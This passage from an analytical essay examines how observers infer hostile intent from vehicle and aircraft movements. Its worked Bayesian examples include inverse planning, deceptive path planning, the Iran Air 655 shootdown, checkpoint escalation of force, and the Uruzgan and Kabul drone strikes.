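High scores on simulated intent can also mean that the task is easy. In *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026), a neural network classified simulated drone behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, but a basic method that used eight summary statistics reached 90 per cent. *Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes* uses clips from Chinese air-combat videos instead of simulated flights, and usefully records the visible evidence separately from the inferred purpose. But scriptwriters decide what the pilots in a drama intend,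 and directors usually want the audience to notice, so intent may be easier to recognise in these clips than in real flights.

Better evidence would need labels from someone who knew the mission independently of the track. In an air exercise, pilots could draw sealed orders, fly as they liked and win points for deceiving the radar crew. The orders would be the labels. The pilots would still be acting, but they would have a reason to hide their aims. Flight plans, radio transcripts and later interviews could be used to label some real encounters.

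A team could measure false alarms more easily by running its program on recorded airline traffic near ships and military aircraft, where almost every "hostile" label would be wrong. Bayizere did a more limited check, comparing the simulated harmless flights with 600 real aircraft tracks.

### A destination inferred from a path

The programs described so far look for movements that resemble an attack. Another approach is to infer the destination from the observed path. *Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains* explains that some older systems compared observations with a library of known plans. This works poorly when someone reaches a goal in a way that isn't in the library.

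Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed in 2009 and 2010 that ordinary planning software could replace the library. Such software normally takes a goal and finds an efficient way to reach it. An observer can run it once for each possible goal and see which goal best explains the observed actions. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people attribute goals in a similar way, which they called inverse planning. In their experiments, people watched an animated figure move around obstacles and rated which of several marked places it was heading for. The model's ratings closely matched theirs. Because the figure was animated, the result doesn't show how often people are right about a real person's goals.

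For destinations, a simple version of the formula is

$$P(G \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(G)\,e^{-\beta \Delta_G}}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\,e^{-\beta \Delta_{G'}}}$$

Here $P(G)$ is the probability of destination $G$ before anyone sees the path. The detour $\Delta_G$ is the distance flown so far plus the shortest remaining distance to $G$, minus the shortest distance from the start to $G$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects efficient routes. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses a closely related formula to model an observer.

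Suppose an aircraft takes off from an airfield 50 kilometres from an airport and 50 kilometres from a warship, which are 60 kilometres apart. It flies 25 kilometres straight towards the warship. For the warship, the detour is zero. The airport is now about 49 kilometres away, so flying there would make the whole trip 74 kilometres, a detour of 24. If both destinations were equally likely at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1 per kilometre,

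$$P(\text{warship}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1 \times 24}} \approx 0.92$$

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If only one flight in 1,000 from that airfield heads for a warship, the same path raises the probability to just over 1 per cent. The formula also estimates only where the aircraft is going, and a pilot who wants to bomb the ship may take the same route as one who wants to photograph it.

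### Paths chosen to mislead

The formula assumes that people take efficient routes to their goals. A pilot who knows this can choose a route that produces the wrong answer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) lists exaggeration and ambiguity among the ways to deceive an observer who expects the best path.

The pilot in the example could keep the destination ambiguous by flying 40 kilometres along the line midway between the airport and the warship. The formula would give each destination a probability of 50 per cent the whole way. Both would then be 30 kilometres away, and both detours would be 20 kilometres. At 250 metres a second, the aircraft would be two minutes from the ship.

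With exaggeration, the pilot could fly 25 kilometres towards the airport, until the formula gave a 92 per cent probability that the airport was the destination, and then turn towards the warship. The warship would not become the more likely destination until the aircraft crossed the midline, about 33 kilometres from the ship. The detour would add 24 kilometres and less than two minutes to the direct route.

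*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes Masters and Sardina's analysis of this problem, in which every path has a last deceptive point, after which the true goal is always the most probable. Once the traveller is close enough to the goal, further deception isn't worth the effort, and the traveller should go straight there. An observer may therefore be able to identify the goal eventually, but the last deceptive point may come too late for a ship's crew to respond.

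An observer can allow for detours by lowering $\beta$, but then honest paths also give less evidence of intent. With $\beta$ at 0.02 per kilometre, the direct flight towards the warship gives a probability of only 62 per cent. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer who can learn over repeated encounters. Learning should help against a smuggler who crosses the same border every week, but it would do little against a pilot who attacks once.

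Deception of this kind takes fuel and time, and sometimes it isn't needed. If a warship lies under an ordinary air route, an attacker can fly straight to the ship on the same track as an airliner, so each can be mistaken for the other.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, was on a half-hour trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship was pursuing Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters when its operators mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack.

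Military aircraft also used the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and the Vincennes was close to the route to Dubai. An airliner bound for Dubai and a fighter bound for the ship would have followed much the same course on a map, so the inverse-planning formula would hardly have distinguished them. Height was more informative, because an airliner that has just taken off climbs towards its cruising height, while a pilot making a low attack has to come down.

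The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar data, which gave investigators something to compare with the crew's accounts. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the Secretary of Defense approved its findings on 19 August, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The differences from the first reports were large:

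| | First reports | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Course | Outside the usual air corridor | Within the corridor |
| Transponder | Mode II, a military signal | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use |

The first three rows come from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, which compared Fogarty's findings with the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crew members had also reported during the encounter that the aircraft was descending. The transponder row reflects what the crew recalled. Snopes reports that every console showed Mode III and none showed Mode II.

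Some of the errors mattered more than others. Fighters often fly at airliner speeds, so the exact speed was weak evidence of what the aircraft was, and a Mode III reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civilian. But the crew also believed that the aircraft had sent a Mode II reply, which would have been strong evidence that it was military, and that it was diving towards the ship, which would have been a reason to fear an attack. The recorded data showed no Mode II reply and no dive.

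Fogarty's report offers an explanation for the Mode II reply. An operator had selected the airliner while it was near Bandar Abbas, but the area the ship was querying for transponder replies didn't move with the aircraft. The operator may therefore have received a reply from a military aircraft at the airfield.

The crew also treated radio silence as a sign of hostility. According to Snopes, the Vincennes called four times on the military emergency frequency and three times on the civilian one, but never on the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner would have been most likely to answer. The silence was weak evidence of hostility because, although an attacker would have ignored the calls, an airline crew talking to controllers might also have missed them or not realised they were being called.

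The program by Bhutia and colleagues might not have done better. Its intent rules use distance and direction, so they would have ignored the climb. Its synthetic airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres a second, while Flight 655 was flying at roughly 180 to 210, which is too fast for the program's airliners and bombers but well within the range of its fighters. The radar echo might have suggested an airliner, but a program trained on those tracks would have been unlikely to recognise one at that speed.

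### What the crew expected

Investigators first had to consider whether the radar system had failed. When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the data and given the captain, Will Rogers, faulty information. The published report concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. After the report of a Mode II signal, key members of the crew seem to have become convinced that they were tracking an F-14 and then interpreted further information to fit, which the published report called "scenario fulfillment".

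The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already in a gun battle, and intelligence reports had warned of Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. All this could reasonably have made an attack seem more likely before anyone looked at the track. The mistake that Fogarty described came afterwards, when the captain heard that the aircraft was descending. It was actually climbing, which should have made an attack seem less likely.

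Psychologists testified to the House Armed Services Committee that October, and Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan explained how expectations can shape what people perceive and remember. On this view, an operator who is sure that a fighter is attacking may glance at a changing number and think it is falling. Several people repeating the label "F-14" add little evidence if they all got it from the first person who said it.

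Expectation may not explain everything. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, later pointed to a confusion over track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, but the system switched to the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. It then reused 4474 for a distant American military aircraft that was descending. If someone asked what 4474 was doing, an operator could have read the display correctly and answered "descending" about the wrong aircraft. Klein's explanation would account for the specific error of reporting the airliner as descending. But the recordings show only what the system held, not which number each person was looking at or what he thought it meant.

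David Carlson, captain of the Sides, followed the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat, even though the Vincennes had labelled it an F-14. His ship wasn't in the gun battle, so he had less reason to expect an attack and more time to think. He also doubted that an Iranian F-14 could do much harm to a ship. His assessment suggests that the track didn't make a hostile classification inevitable, but the two captains' situations differed too much for a firm conclusion.

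Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe said the mistakes weren't due to negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and nobody faced discipline. This is consistent with rules of engagement that judge a commander by the threat he perceives from the information he has. The label "hostile" was still wrong, and unlike most labels of this kind, it could be checked against a flight plan, a passenger list and the ship's recordings.

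Carlucci announced that the Navy would give Aegis operators psychological tests and change how the ships displayed critical information about approaching aircraft. Changing the displays first made sense because the large screens on the Vincennes didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive height readings on a smaller screen while the ship was in a gun battle.

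## Vehicles approaching a checkpoint

Soldiers at a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching car is hostile, meaning that its driver intends to blow it up beside them. They can see the car and perhaps the driver's face, whereas the crew of the Vincennes couldn't see the aircraft they had to classify.

### What soldiers can see

A bomb fits in the boot or under the seats of any ordinary car. A car that sits low on its springs is carrying something heavy, which may be explosives, cement or a full load of passengers. Passengers aren't a reliable sign that a car is safe either. In March 2007 an American general, Michael Barbero, told reporters that insurgents had got a car with two children in the back seat past a Baghdad checkpoint, then blown it up with the children inside.

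An attacker may also behave like someone who needs help. Near Najaf on 29 March 2003, a taxi driver waved American soldiers over to his car and set off a bomb that killed four of them. Two days later, soldiers from the same division fired on a van that kept approaching a checkpoint in the area, killing women and children. The Pentagon said that seven people had died and that the soldiers had fired warning shots. William Branigin, a Washington Post reporter with the unit, reported ten dead and heard the captain shout that his men hadn't fired a warning shot soon enough.

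### Warnings as a test of intent

Because a vehicle's appearance reveals little about its driver's intent, soldiers try to make the driver reveal it. They give a signal that a harmless driver has good reason to obey and that an attacker will probably ignore in order to reach them. If the car keeps coming, they give a stronger signal. The US military calls this escalation of force. The steps varied, but a driver in Iraq or Afghanistan might face a warning sign, then hand signals or a spotlight, then a laser or a flare, then warning shots, and finally shots at the engine or the driver. Soldiers learned short versions such as "shout, show, shove, shoot".

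US Army manuals describe a layout for permanent checkpoints that supports these warnings. Barriers keep cars from leaving the road, then obstacles make them slow down and turn before the search area. A patrol that blocks a road for half an hour has little of this equipment, so it depends much more on the signals.

*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a US Department of Defense study of the war in Afghanistan, points out that soldiers use escalation of force for two purposes. Soldiers facing a crowd that throws stones already know it is hostile and want to use as little force as possible, while soldiers facing an unknown car are trying to find out whether it is hostile. The study found that some troops had shot people for failing to comply even though their behaviour posed no threat. Those troops had treated non-compliance as equivalent to hostile intent.

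### Why innocent drivers keep coming

A warning separates attackers from other drivers only if the other drivers notice it, understand it, have time to obey and believe that stopping is safe. Some troops told the researchers that Afghans behaved inexplicably, but the researchers thought the behaviour often made sense from the driver's point of view.

Drivers may not be looking where they are going. In Kandahar, a car came out of a side street toward a military convoy. A soldier saw that the driver was arguing with his wife, called out "brace for impact!" and let the car hit them. If the soldier had not noticed the argument, he would have seen only a car on a collision course.

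Other drivers see the signal and misread it. Canadian troops introduced green dazzlers, lasers that shine a bright light at a driver to make him stop. Just before issuing them, the Canadians asked some Afghans what they thought. The colour confused the Afghans, because green means go. Signals also differed between regions, units and sometimes patrols, so a driver who knew the procedure in his own village could get it wrong in the next one and risk being shot. The researchers compared this to Europe before a 1968 convention standardised road signs.

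A driver may also think it's dangerous to slow down. An Iraqi interpreter explained that people drove fast because of kidnappings and car bombs, and felt safer if they reached their destination quickly. A driver who hears gunfire and can't tell where it comes from also has a good reason to accelerate, so warning shots meant to test a driver's intent can cause the behaviour that soldiers take as a sign of an attack.

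### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the evening of 4 March 2005, a colleague was driving the Italian intelligence officer Nicola Calipari to Baghdad airport with Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers Calipari had just secured. American soldiers on a slip road opened fire on the car, killing Calipari and wounding Sgrena. The soldiers had blocked the road to protect a convoy carrying the American ambassador, and had already turned back other cars.

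The American and Italian governments published separate reports, which disagree about the warnings and the car's speed. The American report put the speed at about 50 miles an hour and said the soldiers used a spotlight, a green laser and warning shots before they fired to disable the car. It recommended no disciplinary action. The Italian report put the speed at 40 to 50 kilometres an hour (25 to 30 miles an hour). It found that no signs marked the position, that the shooting began almost as soon as the light came on, and that stress and inexperience had probably contributed.

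The disputed speed also determines how much time everyone had. At 50 miles an hour, a car covers 100 metres in about four and a half seconds. At 45 kilometres an hour, it takes eight. At the higher speed, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard will travel about 70 metres before stopping. He could stop in time to pass the test only if he understood the light almost at once.

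Soldiers moved the vehicles before investigators could record their positions, which made the dispute harder to settle. In 2007 an Italian court dismissed a murder case against the American gunner for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on which account was right. But nobody claims that the men in the car meant to attack.

### Two warnings and 10,000 cars

An invented example shows how often a reasonable procedure could go wrong. Suppose 10,000 cars approach a checkpoint and one of them is hostile. A hostile driver ignores the first warning 95 per cent of the time, and an innocent driver 2 per cent of the time. About 200 innocent cars will then keep coming. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a car that ignores the warning is hostile is

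$$P(H \mid \text{ignored}) = \frac{1 \times 0.95}{1 \times 0.95 + 9{,}999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.005$$

The warning has made hostility almost 50 times more likely than before, but that still leaves it at only half a per cent.

The soldiers give a second warning to the cars that are still coming. Hostile drivers ignore it 90 per cent of the time, and the remaining innocent drivers ignore it 20 per cent of the time. About 40 innocent cars are left, and the probability that a remaining car is hostile rises to about 2 per cent. If the soldiers fire on every car that ignores both warnings, they will fire on about 47 innocent cars for each hostile one.

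The second warning adds less than the first because the drivers who missed the first one are no longer a cross-section of the traffic. Many are tired, distracted or strangers to the area, and the same problem may make them miss the next signal too. How much the second warning adds depends on how far the two failures share a cause:

| Remaining innocent drivers who ignore the second warning | Innocent cars still coming | Chance that a car still coming is hostile |
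|---|---|---|
| 2% (no shared cause) | 4 | 18% |
| 20% | 40 | 2% |
| 80% | 160 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 180 | 0.5% |

In the last row, innocent and hostile drivers ignore the second warning equally often, so ignoring it adds no evidence. This could happen if a driver who didn't understand a green light then saw a brighter green light. The soldiers would probably still feel more certain, because they have seen the driver ignore two warnings. A spotlight followed by a speed bump would be a better pair, since a driver who can't interpret the light will still notice the bump.

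The test can also miss attackers. In this example, about one hostile driver in seven obeys one of the two warnings. The true share could be much higher, because an attacker who knows the procedure can stop when told to, as the taxi driver near Najaf did, and wait for the soldiers to come to him.

### What the counts cover

According to the US Department of Defense study, troops in Iraq reported 1,524 escalation-of-force incidents from January to July 2005. In these incidents, 139 Iraqi civilians died and 488 were injured, mostly at checkpoints or near patrols and convoys. Since there were 627 casualties, at least 897 of the incidents hurt no civilians. These figures can't be used to calculate the false-alarm rate in the example, because nobody counted the cars that approached and stopped. They also don't show how many of the drivers were attackers.

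Oppel (2010) reported in the New York Times that troops firing from convoys and checkpoints in Afghanistan had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer. Military officials in Kabul said that none of the victims had turned out to be a danger. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces there, told troops that they had shot "an amazing number of people". Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* quotes more of his remarks. He said he knew of no case in more than nine months in which the vehicle carried a bomb or weapons, and that many had carried families. He added that he wasn't criticising the soldiers.

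McChrystal's remark is strong evidence that few of the people shot were attackers, but it doesn't show that attackers never came. He spoke only of cases he knew about. A car that exploded on the way in would presumably be recorded as a suicide attack, not as an escalation-of-force incident, and an attacker who turned round at the first warning might not be recorded at all. A total of zero could also occur by chance. If each shooting had a 2 per cent chance of involving a real attacker, 50 shootings would include none about 36 per cent of the time.

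The 2010 study covered 43 incidents from January to May of that year. In only four did anyone show clear hostile intent at the outset, for example by throwing rocks. In the other 39, troops were trying to find out whether a threat existed, and 34 of those incidents led to civilian casualties. These figures don't show how often warnings led to civilian casualties overall, because the researchers mostly picked incidents in which civilians were hurt, and they note that no figures exist for drivers whom a warning turned away.

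Broader estimates come largely from CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US military. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, or troops mistaking civilians for enemies. In Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Larry Lewis of CNA calls misidentification the primary cause there and says it often followed from perceived hostile intent. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, describes judgements of hostile intent as a major reason US forces caused civilian casualties.

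These estimates don't give a separate share for misread intent. CNA's examples include girls cutting grass with sickles whom troops took for men with weapons, which is partly a mistake about what the girls were holding. The estimates also cover air strikes and raids as well as checkpoints, and reliable figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. It is also unclear whether the half refers to casualties, as in CNA's account, or to incidents, as in an article in Lawfare. The two shares would differ if some incidents killed many more people than others. Lewis was also the lead analyst of the 2010 study, so its agreement with his later work isn't independent confirmation.

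The more recent CNA (2024) analysis covers more than 2,000 cases from two decades and sorts the failures behind them into four types. Two of these, a poor understanding of the civilian environment and false assumptions, fit the checkpoint shootings well. More accurate weapons wouldn't have prevented these shootings. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that a precision weapon doesn't help civilians if the people firing it mistake them for the enemy.

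### How sure a soldier has to be

A soldier who fires on a car with a 2 per cent chance of being hostile is very probably shooting innocent people. He may still have a case for firing, because letting an attacker through can be far worse than most mistakes. In October 1983, for example, a suicide bomber drove a truck into a barracks in Beirut and killed 241 American servicemen.

Suppose for simplicity that firing always stops the attack and that the soldiers can only fire or let the car through. Let $C_F$ be the harm done by shooting innocent people and $C_M$ the harm done by missing an attacker. Firing does less expected harm if the probability of hostility, $p$, satisfies

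$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a mistaken shooting kills two people and a missed bomber kills eight, and all lives count equally, the threshold is 20 per cent. A car that has ignored both warnings in the example is far below it. If the checkpoint protects a barracks where a bomb would kill 98 people, the threshold drops to 2 per cent, and the same car is just above it even though the evidence about the driver has not changed. With the Beirut death toll the threshold would be 0.8 per cent, and a car that had ignored only one warning would still be below it.

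Soldiers don't calculate like this, and the rules on self-defence don't require them to. They may also reasonably give more weight to the friends beside them than the formula does. The formula also leaves out later effects. According to US counterinsurgency doctrine, killing civilians can drive local people to join or help the insurgents, which would put other soldiers at risk.

A recent bombing can affect a soldier's decision in two ways that are easy to confuse. It makes the soldier more aware of the harm a missed attacker could do, which lowers the threshold, the probability of hostility at which the soldier will fire. It may also be a sign that more attackers are in the area, which makes any given car more likely to be hostile. If one car in 1,000 were hostile instead of one in 10,000, a car that ignored both warnings in the example would have about an 18 per cent chance of being hostile.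 The soldiers who fired on the van near Najaf had reason to make both adjustments. Software trained on their decisions would learn their threshold along with whatever they had noticed about the cars.

Some troops in Afghanistan told the 2010 researchers that they disagreed with holding fire when doing so put them or their unit at risk. The available evidence suggests that restraint was less dangerous than they feared. Lewis found no apparent increase in friendly casualties as the coalition reduced civilian harm. *Protecting Civilians Is a Crucial Policy for U.S. Military, Report Says*, from the United States Institute of Peace, reports a similar finding and adds that the American and NATO share of civilian deaths fell from 39 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent in 2012. But these results cover the whole campaign, including air strikes, where the new rules had most of their early effect, so they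 don't show what would happen if soldiers at a particular checkpoint waited two seconds longer.

### Changes to checkpoints

The American report on Calipari's death recommended clearer signs and more obstacles, such as spike strips and temporary speed bumps. Obstacles slow innocent drivers whether or not they understand what the soldiers want. In the invented example, if better signs and barriers cut the share of innocent drivers who fail the first test from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, false alarms would drop from 200 to 20, and the chance that a car failing the test was hostile would rise to about 4.5 per cent. Obstacles also give soldiers more time. Concrete walls reduce the number of people a bomb can kill, so a car must be more likely to be hostile before shooting is justified.

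US forces in Iraq made a concerted effort to reduce civilian casualties from mid-2005, which Lewis writes was "widely seen as successful". He gives no figures for individual measures, so it is unclear how much signs, barriers or training each contributed. Later in the war, the headquarters in Baghdad still complained of too few non-lethal tools and too little training with them. The lessons from Iraq did not seem to reach Afghanistan, where such shootings became the largest cause of civilian casualties from coalition forces in the first half of 2010.

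The evidence on warning devices is also mostly the judgement of the people who used them. Lewis says that lasers and pen flares helped calm situations, but that troops didn't always have or use them. Commanders in southern Afghanistan believed that a ban on warning shots had increased civilian casualties because it removed a step before lethal force. That is plausible. Warning shots can frighten drivers into speeding up, but they may still be better than no signal. Some of the equipment sent out in 2010 didn't suit the task. The Marines' list included plastic shields and shin guards, which protect troops against a stone-throwing crowd but don't help them judge a distant car.

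Foreign troops working alongside Afghan forces tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those operating alone. The Afghans could more easily tell ordinary local behaviour from a threat and talk to the people involved, though the two kinds of operation may also have differed in how dangerous they were. The 2010 study recommended using the same signals everywhere, teaching the public what they meant, and asking Afghans which were easiest to understand.

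Soldiers can sometimes avoid having to test a driver's intent. In one incident in Afghanistan, troops waiting to cross a road signalled oncoming traffic to stop. When one vehicle didn't stop, they escalated their response and caused a civilian casualty. The researchers suggested that the troops could have let the vehicle pass before crossing.

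## Vehicles followed by drone in Uruzgan and Kabul

On 21 February 2010, an American drone crew watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for more than three hours before helicopters fired on them. On 29 August 2021, other crews followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours before one of them fired a missile at it. All the dead were civilians. Unlike soldiers at a checkpoint, who often have no time to look again, these crews had hours, and they used much of that time to collect further signs of a threat they already expected.

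### What the watchers log

A pattern of life starts from a lead, such as a phone, an informant's tip, or a house that analysts already connect with an armed group. A drone circles overhead while analysts note who comes and goes, which vehicle they use, how long they stay and whom they meet. A few hours of footage show a route with stops, and several weeks show where a person sleeps and works and which days are unusual. If someone drives from the watched house to a new address, analysts may start watching that address too. Planners also use the footage to count bystanders and find an hour when few are near.

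The US military came to rely on this method because its enemies in Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia rarely wore uniforms. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman traces the reasoning to a 2013 article by Letitia Long, who then ran the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial pictures. In a slide that Long quoted, a defence contractor wrote that where friend and enemy look the same, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible", that motion is the first indication of activity, and that patterns of change give the context for intent.

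Motion is easy to record, but the activity behind it is harder to work out, and the intent is harder still. A man planning an ambush may drive to a meeting exactly as his neighbour drives to a wedding. Analysts therefore rely heavily on where people go and whom they meet. A stop at a suspected bomb-maker's house counts against a visitor only to the extent that plotters stop there more often than relatives and delivery drivers do, which is hard to judge because analysts seldom know how many delivery drivers visit.

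Observers can keep a detailed log and still misidentify the people in it. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a US task force that watched a pickup in Somalia on 1 April 2018 and noted when each "ADM", or adult male, got in or out, where he walked and what he did. The task force mistook Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam for one man. The two had caught a ride to visit relatives, and a drone strike killed them both. A Pentagon investigation found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

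### Three vehicles near Khod

In Uruzgan, an American special forces team and Afghan soldiers had gone to the village of Khod to look for insurgents. Before dawn, the crew of a gunship overhead saw vehicles flashing their headlights a few miles away. Intercepted calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering for an attack, so the team had some reason to worry about vehicles on the road.

Three groups of people then had to agree on what the vehicles were. A Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada controlled the camera. Video screeners at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat window. The crew radioed information to the special forces team. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the ground commander was seven miles from the vehicles and couldn't see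 them, so he relied on what the crew told him.

Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army led the investigation. His findings and a transcript of the crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times later obtained, show how the labels changed as they were relayed to the commander. Early on, the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The crew doubted the report and complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew later told the team that the screeners could see 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children.

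The team asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The drone's camera operator said they looked more like adolescents or teenagers, and the pilot agreed. The screeners then revised their count to one adolescent. The team's radio operator replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although the question had been about age.

Each of these changes is small, but a commander who hears "child" will probably think of someone he must protect, while "adolescent" can include a boy old enough to carry a rifle. "Military-aged male", American shorthand for a man or teenage boy old enough to fight, is closer to a hostile label because it refers to fighting, yet it describes most men in any village. An observer can roughly estimate age and sex from a video, but neither shows whether someone belongs to an armed group. The estimates were also wrong, since the vehicles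 were carrying several women and very young children.

The crew also changed descriptions of movement. At 5.17 in the morning, the screeners described adult men standing or sitting, but the crew told the team that the passengers were carrying out a "tactical maneuver". McHale identified this as one of the assessments that influenced the decision to strike, and wrote that the crew had neither the training nor the tactical expertise to make it.

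Other ordinary behaviour counted against the travellers. When the travellers got out to pray at dawn, members of the crew took this as confirmation that they were Taliban, though most Afghan travellers might do the same. The crew looked hard for rifles and, when they couldn't make any out clearly, talked about fighters hiding weapons under their clothes. The vehicles looked like reinforcements while they drove towards Khod. When the road later took them away from the village, Stars and Stripes reports, the special forces mistook the vehicles for a Taliban force trying to outflank them.

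Both directions can't be evidence of an attack. Let $H$ stand for "the convoy is hostile" and $E$ for "it drives towards the village". Then

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The probability before anyone sees which way the convoy drives is an average of the two probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each direction is. Suppose it is 30 per cent, and the convoy is equally likely to drive towards the village or away from it. If driving towards the village would raise the probability to 40 per cent, driving away has to lower it to 20. An observer who would raise it in both cases isn't learning anything from the direction.

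Helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the convoy a little before nine. The drone crew recognised women and children among the survivors only after the strike. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) gives the official count as up to 23 people killed and 12 injured. The passengers included shopkeepers, students and people seeking medical treatment, who were travelling together because the road was dangerous.

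McHale concluded that the ground commander didn't clearly know who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed inaccurate reporting by the drone crew, who had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, and poorly functioning command posts that had failed to give the commander evidence against an attack. The US Air Force (2010) put more weight on the whole network and listed problems with communication, experience and decisions in both ground and air units. This seems fairer than blaming the crew alone, because the team on the ground had suggested that an attack was imminent and was asking for information about it.

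Suchman cites the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who argues that more accurate vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when the people on the screen already seem dangerous. The transcript only partly supports her. The screeners watched the same video and did see children, so the video contained useful information. That information had much less effect once it passed through people who expected fighters.

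### The white Toyota in Kabul

The Kabul strike came during the American evacuation from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, later said that more than 60 pieces of intelligence had pointed to another imminent attack. A white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in the intelligence, which also identified a compound that the attack's planners were supposedly using.

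On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at that compound, and as many as six drones followed it for the rest of the day. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation that owned the car. The New York Times reconstructed his day from security-camera footage and interviews with colleagues. The newspaper later sued for documents from the military's own investigation, and published parts of them in January 2023. Together with statements by McKenzie and the Air Force inspector general, they give two explanations of nearly everything the watchers saw:

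| What the watchers saw | Their reading at the time | The later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stopped at a suspected Islamic State compound | This was the attackers' car | Ahmadi called at his director's home to collect a laptop |
| Someone handed over a bag | It might hold explosives | It was a computer bag |
| The car took an "erratic route" with several stops | The driver was trying to evade surveillance | He was giving colleagues lifts and visiting a police station about permission to hand out food |
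| Men carefully loaded bulky packages | Their size and handling suggested explosives | The men were loading water containers because Ahmadi's neighbourhood was short of water |
| The car entered a courtyard near the airport | An attack was close, and a strike there would endanger few bystanders | Ahmadi had come home, and children ran out to meet him |
| A fireball followed the missile | Explosives in the car had gone off | Military investigators thought a gas tank had probably ignited, and experts consulted by the newspaper found no sign of a bomb |

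The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the attack a "righteous strike". McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its reconstruction.

Most of the interpretations in the middle column were possible. A bomber might handle a package carefully and avoid a direct route, but someone moving a full container of water also handles it carefully, and someone running errands for an office makes several stops. The signs seemed to support one another mainly because the watchers interpreted them all assuming this was the attackers' car.

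### Confirmation bias over eight hours

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported on the strike in November 2021. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed it to errors in execution combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that fit existing beliefs. He also said the strike cell, the group that controlled the drones and decided on the strike, never found the Corolla it was looking for. The intelligence about a Corolla may therefore have been right, even though the strike cell followed the wrong car.

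Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kabul has 5,000 white Corollas and one carries a bomb. That car is certain to visit a particular compound that day, and one in 500 of the innocent Corollas will also go there. About ten innocent cars will then turn up, so a Corolla seen at the compound has only about a 9 per cent chance of being the one with the bomb. If analysts have misidentified the compound, as the newspaper's account of Ahmadi's stop suggests, a visit there barely changes the chance from one in 5,000.

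Suppose next that the crew sees eight things that a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to do. These should leave the odds at one to ten. But someone who already suspects the driver may treat each one as half as likely again for a bomber. The odds then become

$$\frac{1}{10} \times 1.5^8 \approx 2.6$$

or a probability of about 72 per cent. After 16 such events it would be over 98 per cent. The crew has learned nothing about the driver, but each extra hour has made them surer. A longer watch helps only if they can recognise neutral evidence as neutral.

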